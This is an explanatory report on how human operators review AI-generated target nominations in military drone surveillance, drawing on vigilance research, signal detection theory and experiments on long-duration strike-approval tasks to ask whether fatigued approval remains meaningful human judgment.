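# Human vigilance and moral agency in long-duration AI-assisted surveillance and targeting

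## How a machine's proposed target reaches a human for approval

Armed forces look for targets using cameras on drones, aircraft and satellites. For most of the history of this work, people searched all the images themselves. Since 2017 the United States has also fielded software that searches them. The software marks objects, compares them with other intelligence and presents possible targets to a person, who approves or rejects them. Israel and Ukraine use broadly similar systems.

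US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the most visible form of that judgment is a person's approval. But an operator who has watched a quiet street for seven hours, or who has two hundred more proposals to review before the shift ends, can approve a target by pressing the same button as someone who is rested and suspicious. Whether that approval still counts as a decision is partly a question for psychology, which has decades of research on fatigue during monitoring and trust in machines, and partly a question for moral philosophy and law.

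### The people around the screen

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, is flown remotely and takes many people to operate. The pilot and the sensor operator work side by side in a ground control station, often on another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator controls the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles (Aviation Today, 2017). A mission intelligence coordinator links the crew to the intelligence staff, and a separate team near the war zone handles take-off, according to Clausen's Air Force account of the job, *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*.

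Image analysts watch the same video from yet another location. In 2017 The Washington Post spent a day with a team of them at a base outside Hampton, Virginia. One, an airman named Courtney, had watched live footage from Iraq and Syria for ten hours a day, four days a week, for more than three years, and her interpretation of it helped pilots decide when to shoot. A commander above the crew and analysts decides whether to approve a strike. A military lawyer advises the commander on whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive.

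According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*, Reaper missions can run past 20 hours, and crews cover the day in three shifts, flying for eight hours at most. The incoming crew discuss their sleep, stress and health, take a final briefing from the outgoing crew and swap in one at a time, sensor operator first, so that the mission never stops. By then, according to Air Force Reserve Command, an analyst has already told them about possible targets, the armed groups in the area and those groups' habits.

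Crews then mostly watch buildings or villages. Much of this is "pattern of life" monitoring, which means watching a person or place for long enough to learn its routine, such as who sleeps in the house, when the children leave, and which car comes on Thursdays. Knowing the routine helps a crew tell a fighter from a neighbour, notice a departure from habit, and pick a moment when fewer bystanders are around. The monitoring takes days or weeks, so no one person sees all of it, and the person who fires may have seen very little. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews still in training fly over combat zones, and that if a crew is not qualified to carry out a strike, a qualified pilot takes over to shoot.

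### From detection to strike, with software

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the steps of targeting in US Army exercises. Soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, keep only the lawful and valid ones, rank those by priority, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and fire. Analysts then examine the damage.

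A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends options at some or all of these steps but leaves the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which the algorithm suggests and a human expert accepts or rejects. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes three jobs such a system can do: describing (collecting and organising data), predicting (finding patterns and estimating what comes next) and prescribing (advising on what to do). The further along that list a system goes, the more of the analysis it does before the person sees anything.

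The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

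The system first adds object detection. Computer-vision models trained on large numbers of images scan live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles, for example, a vehicle or a person. This helps because there is too much imagery for people to search unaided. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, which the system lets them do quickly.

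The next step is data fusion, which puts reports from many sensors on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts had previously gone from terminal to terminal, sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest gathering data.

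In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the software ranks ways of hitting a target after a user has chosen that target from the detected objects. It proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user selects the target, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

The software influences the choice itself earlier and less obviously, by affecting which of many thousands of objects anyone looks at. A target nomination is a proposal, produced or ranked by software, to consider a person, vehicle or place for attack. A marked object becomes one when it enters the workflow as a candidate for attack. Some systems, including the Israeli ones used in Gaza, produce nominations more directly than Maven does in these demonstrations.

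Detecting an object establishes much less than identifying it as a target. In 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that the attack killed two men and that a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

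The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error came at the next step, identification. In the middle of a raid, somebody had to judge who was in a vehicle that no person had noticed until the software detected it.

### What the software saves

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS repeats the figure. Kahn and colleagues give it as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, which looks like a slip, because Probasco's comparison shows a hundredfold difference in staff.

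The comparison needs some care because it sets an exercise with practice targets against a war, and it covers staffing and output without giving an error rate for either cell. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or quality of judgment, but its supporting measurements are all of speed, volume or staffing. If Cukor is right, many of the other 1,980 people were probably moving data, which no longer needs people to do it. But some were presumably looking at evidence, and each of them might have noticed an error.

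Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since given a steeper figure. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds of work per strike, down from four hours if the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days. Sankar's company sells the system, and he was talking about planning, so other people may well review the targets separately. He also denied that AI picks the targets, but even if he is right, a great deal can still depend on how closely someone else reviews them.

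Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, came to Maven after computer vision. Users ask them questions in ordinary English and have them work through documents. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draw up courses of action, and that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An unnamed official of the same agency credited the models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Palantir also supplies tools that let users build their own assistants.

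Anthropic's Claude did this work at first. The Pentagon dropped it in 2026, after the company refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. A month later Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, from which the people who build applications choose.

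User satisfaction and speed are poor measures of how often a model is wrong, or how easily a reviewer could tell. Anyone can check a yellow box around a truck against the picture. But if the model writes a paragraph saying that the truck's movements over two weeks suggest a weapons courier, the reviewer would have to go back through the underlying detections to check it, which is work the tool is largely meant to save.

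### Consent, exception and the two kinds of duration

Ratification is a human decision to approve or reject a nomination that the human did not make. In the older job, an analyst who spotted a truck and grew suspicious of it already had some reason for the suspicion. A ratifier is given the suspicion first and has to work out the reasons for it afterwards, if there is time.

Designers of automated systems can arrange human approval in two ways. Under management by consent, the system acts only if a person agrees, while under management by exception it acts unless a person objects. Bode describes much the same contrast. An operator "in the loop" has to authorise the release of force, while an operator "on the loop" may have only a time-limited veto over a system that detects targets and fires by itself. The two approaches differ most when the person does nothing, whether from sleep, distraction,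 overload or doubt, because the strike then goes ahead only under management by exception.

Maven, as the Pentagon demonstrates it, works by consent. A user has to order the strike, and Probasco describes a workflow that sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Parts of the process still work by exception, meaning that a result stands unless someone intervenes. If the software marks a truck but misses a family in the courtyard beside it, nobody is asked to approve the omission, and it stands unless someone happens to look. A reviewer who habitually approves everything without an obvious defect is also, in effect, managing by exception, whatever the procedure says. Requiring consent therefore does not guarantee against what Bode calls an "ornamental" human, one who is present but makes no difference.

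Reviewers face two kinds of strain, which are easy to confuse because both get called fatigue. The first is the long watch, hours spent on one scene with few events, like Courtney's ten-hour days or a crew's shift over a single compound. The watcher typically fails by missing an event, or by half seeing it and filling in the rest. The second is the long queue, a large number of nominations that each need an answer, day after day. Here the reviewer typically fails by answering without examining the nomination.

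Software like Maven does some of the watching and produces things to review, so it moves people from the watch towards the queue. Somebody usually still has to observe a target before a strike, and the same person may do both jobs in a week. The queue is growing. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users doubled between January and September 2026, during a war with Iran in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Army leaders told Probasco's team they hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a single cell of 20 people made all those decisions and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds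 per decision.

### What an approval has to do

More human involvement is not always better. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles it more safely and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible. Kahn concludes that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that training, testing and procedure do more for safety. The analogy to targeting is limited, because a good launch is easy to recognise and the Navy has seen a great many of them, whereas whether the men in a truck were fighters may stay in dispute for years, as it did at Barisha.

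Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are mistakes. A reviewer who approves all 100 changes nothing. One who rejects 10 at random looks more conscientious in the records, but on average stops one mistake and nine correct nominations. Of the 90 that go forward, 9 are still wrong, the same one in ten as before. A rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is catching mistakes. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the right ones, which requires some evidence beyond the machine's own label, time to look at it, and the authority to refuse. A person eight hours into a watch, or four hundred nominations into a queue, may no longer be able to make that distinction.

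## Why attention to rare signals declines with time

People who watch for something rare get worse at catching it, often within half an hour. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s but still disagree about what gets worse. A watcher may fail to report a fighter because they can no longer tell fighters from farmers, because they have grown reluctant to report anything, or because their mind has wandered, and the log doesn't show which.

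*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as time spent watching increases. It differs from sleepiness, fatigue and boredom. Sleepiness is a drop in arousal, the body's general readiness to react, and it slows a person at everything, whereas vigilance is directed at something in particular. Fatigue is the broader wearing-out that follows long effort of any kind, and boredom is a feeling about the task. Any of these can damage vigilance (sleep loss steepens the decrement, especially in demanding tasks), but a well-rested person can show the decrement too. If an incoming Reaper crew discusses its sleep and stress before a shift, the discussion may identify sleepy members, but it can't detect a decline that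 starts during the shift.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Despite extensive training and strong motivation, they missed more blips as the watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force. The RAF needed to know how long a radar operator's shift should be, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

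Mackworth simulated the radar with a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Observers watched for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In one recent task, where people watch a stream of images for the few that stay on screen slightly longer than the rest, the decline appears within three minutes.

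If those figures apply to drone crews, an eight-hour shift limit does little to prevent the vigilance decrement, because most of the decline would occur within the first half hour. The limit helps with fatigue and sleepiness, which build up later.

The smooth curve is an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow it. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical objection that experimenters create the decrement by imposing a pointless vigil on people who did not choose it. Researchers have found similar declines among drivers supervising automated cars and in military monitoring tasks, which counts against his view. But a study of radiologists reading mammograms found no drop in sensitivity with time. This might be because mammograms stay on the screen until the reader has finished with them, or because a missed cancer has consequences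 that a missed double jump does not.

### Two ways to miss a signal

A fall in detection rate, say from 85 percent of signals at the start of a watch to 70 percent later, is ambiguous. Signals may have become harder for the watcher to tell from everything else, or the watcher may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to vigilance in the early 1960s, uses counts of false alarms as well as hits to separate these possibilities.

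The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies between events, with non-signals forming a bell curve along a scale of evidence and signals forming another of the same width, further up the scale. The observer sets a threshold, k, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. The scale's zero is the average non-signal, its unit is the curves' standard deviation, and d′ is the position of the average signal.

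The hit rate, H, is the share of signals above k, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals above it. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In these terms z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the one from the other removes the threshold and leaves

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, or how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, whatever their readiness to respond. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between the two curves. That distance is k − d′/2, which works out as

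c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

An observer with a criterion of zero has no bias towards answering "signal" or "no signal". An observer with a positive criterion, which psychologists call conservative, requires more evidence before reporting a signal.

The table shows how the same fall in hits, from 85 to 70 percent, can come about in three ways.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
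| Later: demands more evidence | 70% | 4% | 2.28 | 0.61 |
| Later: discriminates less well | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Later: stops attending about 18% of the time | 70% | 8.2% | about 1.9 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the watcher has lost almost no sensitivity and has only become less willing to report a signal. In the third, sensitivity has dropped. The criterion has also risen there, although the watcher's threshold has not moved, because the midpoint has moved towards that threshold. The watcher in the last row performs exactly as well as at the start when paying attention and reports nothing the rest of the time. Hits and false alarms therefore fall by the same proportion, and the formulas indicate a loss of sensitivity that did not happen.

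### Does sensitivity really fall?

Early studies disagreed about why detections decline during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that time on watch changes the observer's criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, notes that Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. By the end of the 1970s Raja Parasuraman had a rule that seemed to fit most of the results. Sensitivity fell only if events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Noticing that one tone is slightly louder than usual requires such a comparison, but detecting a tone in a burst of noise does not, because the burst contains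 everything needed for the judgment.

Much pattern-of-life work has that memory component. A car is out of place on a Thursday only by comparison with earlier Thursdays.

Judi See and colleagues then challenged the rule in a 1995 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. They compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average decline was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed one. The largest average in any category, 0.91, came from slow tasks with no memory comparison, where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss, although only seven conditions fell into that category. See's team divided each decline by a measure of error that leaves out stable differences between people, which tends to produce larger numbers than more familiar effect sizes.

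In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of this sensitivity loss was an illusion, because modern vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer sees 100 non-signals in each period and never raises a false alarm. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers substitute a small number, commonly half of one false alarm, or 0.5 percent. If hits then fall from 85 to 70 percent, calculated d′ drops from 3.61 to 3.10. But the observer may only have become more reluctant to report a signal. With a constant true d′ of 3.9, the false-alarm rate would have fallen from about 0.2 percent to 0.04 percent, a change too small to detect in 100 trials. Skinner and Giesbrecht likewise argue in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that when false alarms start near zero, researchers can't distinguish a more conservative criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

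Thomson's team tested the idea by making false alarms more common. People watched a stream of words for 12 minutes and responded to four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which were animals without four legs. Across all responses, both groups showed the usual loss of sensitivity and a more conservative criterion. When the researchers analyzed only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

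Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied with many objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Participants did the task online, in places of their own choosing and possibly with other people present. The task was also shorter than the watches used in this field, which usually last from 30 minutes to several hours. The lures added a third kind of stimulus, so an observer might use one threshold between ordinary words and lures and another between lures and targets, but the standard formulas do not allow for two thresholds. They also pointed out that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of the criterion as well as of d′.

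Fraulini and colleagues' complaint about length is weak, because they themselves cite sensitivity losses within five minutes. Their complaint about lures is stronger. If too few false alarms make both measures unreliable, then Thomson's team cannot rule out a loss of sensitivity, but the older studies that reported one are also in doubt. Fraulini and colleagues accept that the criterion shifts but dispute that this explains the whole decline.

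More recent studies have largely avoided the problem by varying signal strength and plotting the share of "yes" answers at each level. The plot is an S-shaped curve, and each kind of failure changes it differently. A more conservative criterion shifts the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they answer "yes". Lost sensitivity flattens the slope. Random guessing raises the bottom of the curve, and lapses of attention lower the top, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals.

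*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found a shifted criterion, lost sensitivity and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate report that when other researchers applied it to a large existing data set, the analysis attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses instead. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) tested 356 people in conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They judged 40 times a minute, through flickering noise, whether two small marks stood too far apart. The criterion rose, lapses became more common and lucky guesses became rarer, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The paper also traced an earlier study's apparent loss to a badly specified statistical model.

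Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) support that result in a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. But an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found a large fall in d′ among people who got no feedback on their performance. Its researchers calculated d′ from overall hits and false alarms, however, and the last row of the table shows how lapses alone can produce such a fall. Klein and Feltmate, writing before the 2026 experiments, thought it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of vigil. That still seems fair, since nobody has run the new method on every kind of task. The evidence for lapses and a rise in the criterion is much stronger.

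If the ability to tell signals from noise survives, a person in the seventh hour may still be able to judge a scene properly when something makes them look at it, which is somewhat reassuring for supervisors. Lapses of attention are more worrying because they make the watcher miss obvious signals as well as faint ones.

### Overload or underload

One of the most widely cited explanations is resource depletion, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replenish it. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) noted that people who do vigilance tasks rate them as mentally demanding on NASA's standard workload questionnaire, contrary to the traditional view that such work is tedious but easy. Fraulini and colleagues add physiological evidence that blood flows more slowly through the brain as a watch goes on, and slows more in tasks that require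 comparison with memory. Harder tasks also often produce steeper declines in vigilance.

None of this quite identifies the resource. People may rate a dull task as hard work precisely because it takes effort to stay with something dull, and blood flow might slow because they have stopped trying. One candidate for the missing fuel is glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues mention reports that low blood sugar left sustained attention unharmed. (The brain also stores some energy as glycogen, which might cover the shortfall.)

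Underload theories hold that a monotonous task bores people, so they begin to do it mindlessly and their attention moves to their own thoughts. In support of this, people have done worse on an easy watch alone than when they also had a second task, and they report more off-task thoughts as time passes. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the mind wandering and the decline in performance. That is hard to explain if the decline is simply due to depleted attentional resources. Mackworth's results partly support underload theories, since a telephone call in the middle of the watch could restore performance. But urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so wanting to do well is apparently not enough.

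Several newer theories try to combine the two. In the resource-control account, which Thomson and colleagues proposed before their experiment with the animals, a person's mental capacity stays constant, but the mind wanders by default and the control that holds attention on the task weakens over time. In the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing the task against the value of thinking about something else, and an hour without a signal makes continuing seem less worthwhile. Other theories hold that people perform best at a moderate workload and worse above or below it, but that finding has not always replicated. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the decrement.

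The theories predict different effects from software that takes over the routine searching. If attention declines because watching exhausts people, the software gives them a rest. If it declines because too little happens, the software leaves them even less to do, and they should get worse at the job.

### Rarity without the clock

A simpler explanation for the rising criterion is that people's expectations change. They arrive from briefings or training sessions that contain many examples of signals, so they expect signals to be common. As they learn that signals are rare, their rate of "yes" answers drifts down towards the true rate of signals. This explanation does not require exhaustion, so if it is right, rarity should cause misses even when people have not been watching for long.

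In classic vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, but airport screeners and radiologists search images that stay up until they choose to move on. Their targets are also very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Laboratory studies of visual search had mostly put a target in half or all of the images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner made targets rare and found that people became far more likely to miss them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Across experiments of this type, making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised the miss rate from about 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

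Expertise does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites tests in which trained radiologists and airport security officers showed it, and others in which drivers overlooked road hazards more often when hazards were rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Rarity made the criterion more conservative by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a common sign that disappointing findings went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

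Attention also plays some part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images, and attributed most of the misses on rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). But lapses alone should also lower measured d′, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop, so a real change in how much evidence people demand probably also contributes.

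### When the signal is a wrong nomination

Someone reviewing targets nominated by software is also looking for something rare, in this case a mistaken nomination rather than an enemy. Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) foresaw a similar problem in 1977 for air traffic controllers working with automation. Controllers would intervene only occasionally, but would have to stay alert for faults the computer had failed to detect, which might be very rare.

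In detection theory terms, a hit now means vetoing a wrong nomination, a miss means approving a wrong one, and a false alarm means vetoing a right one. The word "conservative" is misleading here, because a reviewer with a conservative criterion issues fewer vetoes, and so approves more strikes, just as a radar operator with a conservative criterion raises fewer alarms.

None of these experiments used target nominations, which are less clear-cut than double jumps, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong. At the rates in the first row of the table, they veto 85 of the wrong nominations and 90 of the right ones. Later, with the stricter criterion of the second row, they veto 70 wrong ones and 36 right ones, so the number of mistaken targets that get through doubles from 15 to 30. To a commander who sees only the totals, this would look like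 an improvement, because vetoes have fallen from 175 to 106 and correct targets are held up much less often.

Nor is the reviewer necessarily being lazy. Detection theory also gives the best possible criterion for a given situation. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, sets out the formula, which in the terms of a veto becomes

β = (right nominations / wrong nominations) × (stakes of a right nomination / stakes of a wrong one)

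The stakes of a right nomination are the value of approving it plus the loss from vetoing it by mistake, and those of a wrong nomination are the value of vetoing it plus the loss from letting it through. The result, β, is the threshold for a veto, which makes sense only when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the nomination is wrong as if it is right. β is another way of expressing the criterion, c, since c = ln(β)/d′.

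Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, which is good, and treats both kinds of error as equally serious. If one nomination in ten is wrong, β is 9, and the ideal reviewer catches 46 percent of the mistakes. If the software improves until only one in a hundred is wrong, β rises to 99, and the same reviewer catches just under 10 percent. Out of 1,000 nominations, ten are now mistaken, and nine of those go through. The better software has saved many people, but the human check now contributes almost nothing, even though the reviewer is fully alert and making the best decisions available.

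Reviewers will catch more mistakes if they count a wrongful strike as much worse than a missed opportunity. If it is 99 times as bad, β falls back to 1 and the reviewer catches 84 percent of the mistakes, but also vetoes about 157 correct nominations to stop eight wrong ones. Someone with authority has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. Otherwise each reviewer will decide privately, probably influenced by the length of the queue.

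Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without this feedback the shift is smaller, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, so that people start including doubtful cases in a category as examples of it become rarer. A reviewer of nominations may never find out who was in the truck, so rarity might suppress vetoes less than it does in the laboratory. On the other hand, Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis in which people judge how common signals are from how often they say "yes". A reviewer who seldom vetoes would then take their own record as evidence that the software seldom errs, and veto even less often.

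Lapses may also take a different form in this job. When Mackworth's observers stopped paying attention, they did nothing, which under management by consent would at least delay the strike. But an inattentive reviewer with hundreds of nominations to clear will probably keep pressing the usual button, which is nearly always the one that approves.

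## Long watches by drone crews and image analysts

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who could only watch a pointer, drone crews have an aircraft to fly and colleagues to talk to, but long stretches of their job are just as empty. MIT News reports that crews of the Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force flew before the Reaper, worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of that time watching and waiting. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a pilot who said 90 percent of the job was boring.

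Sceptics of vigilance research argue that real monitors take breaks, chat and switch between jobs, which could let their attention recover. Laboratory tasks usually prevent this, so the steep decline in the first half hour might be partly a product of the laboratory. Comparing how many targets crews miss in the first and eighth hours of real missions would test this directly. The available evidence is less direct and comes from simulators of varying realism and from tests that real crews took before and after work.

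### Watching streets and maps

*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes an experiment with a task similar to an image analyst's. Sixteen people who worked at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio watched simulated video of two street intersections for 45 minutes. The video showed ordinary city life, with a suspicious act about every two and a half minutes that typically lasted about 11 seconds. The watchers caught fewer of these acts in the second 15 minutes than in the first, then partly recovered in the third. False alarms also fell and then rose, so the early drop in detections may have occurred because the watchers required stronger evidence before reporting an act.

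The same people took a standard 12-minute vigilance test, in which they picked out the letter O from similar shapes. Their scores did not predict how well they did with the video. Sixteen people are too few to reveal a modest relationship, but the result gives the sceptics a little support.

The US Army tested a longer watch in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). Twenty-two soldiers, who were not drone operators, worked in a drone training simulator for four hours, with a 15-minute break halfway. They watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. There were four events per minute in the quiet half of the mission and 19 per minute in the busy half.

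In the quiet half, accuracy averaged about 92 percent for the first 15 minutes, 88 percent for the next 15 and roughly 80 percent after that. In the busy half, it stayed at about 91 percent. Averaged across both halves, response time rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds by 45 minutes.

This matches the timing seen in laboratory studies and fits the underload theories, because people did worse when they had less to do. But the decline in the quiet half only just reached statistical significance, and an analysis of both halves together found no reliable effect on accuracy. When the soldiers returned for a second day, their accuracy fell in the busy half too. They had also gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, as the researchers had instructed, which might have made the watch harder than it would be for a crew that could have caffeine.

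On the second day, Kelley and colleagues tried two remedies. One group had the extra job of keeping a camera pointed at a target by hand. Another wore a visor that shone blue-green light at them for five minutes before each half. A third group got neither. Because of pandemic delays, two of the groups had five people and one had ten. Neither remedy showed a clear benefit, but groups that small could only have revealed a very large one, so both might still work.

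### Two hours of strike decisions

In 2019, researchers at the University of Central Florida published an experiment, run with the Air Force Research Laboratory, that involved approving something, unlike those two tasks. It is the closest model of ratification over a long session.

After about an hour of training, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. As the drones passed target sites, images entered a queue. In the "weapon release" task, each image showed two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Software drew red boxes around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or reverse it before the image expired.

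Each student faced 60 of these decisions, about one every two minutes. They also counted green diamonds in 60 easier images and did occasional other tasks, such as answering chat messages and spotting unidentified aircraft.

The software's recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 of the students and 60 percent for the other 64. An earlier review of 20 studies had put the break-even point for this kind of aid at about 70 percent, so the less accurate software was probably worse than none.

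The table shows how much the accuracy of the strike decisions changed from the first 15 minutes. The figures are standardised effect sizes, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Minutes | Software right 86.7% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 31–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 46–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* |
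| 61–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 76–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 91–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 106–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the poorer software, accuracy held for 45 minutes, stayed low for an hour and then recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the better software, accuracy dipped early and then slumped for half an hour in the second hour. The long slump started later than the usual laboratory decline. The researchers suggest that the work was light enough to drain people's mental resources only slowly. Students rated the workload at about 36 out of 100 but reported a very large loss of engagement. After 45 minutes, they also let more images expire unopened.

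Differences between the images probably explain some of the rise and fall in performance from block to block. Each 15-minute block had only seven to nine strike decisions, and the software's accuracy varied a little between blocks. In the diamond-counting task, both groups did much worse in the second and fourth blocks than in the third, which is hard to explain by fatigue. Differences between the images are less likely to explain why the group with poor software was less accurate over the whole hour.

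The researchers attribute the final recovery to motivation, because students could see on the map that the drones were nearly at the end of their routes. If that is right, the students could still tell the tanks apart during the bad hour but were not trying as hard. Performance at the end of a shift would then be a poor guide to performance in the middle.

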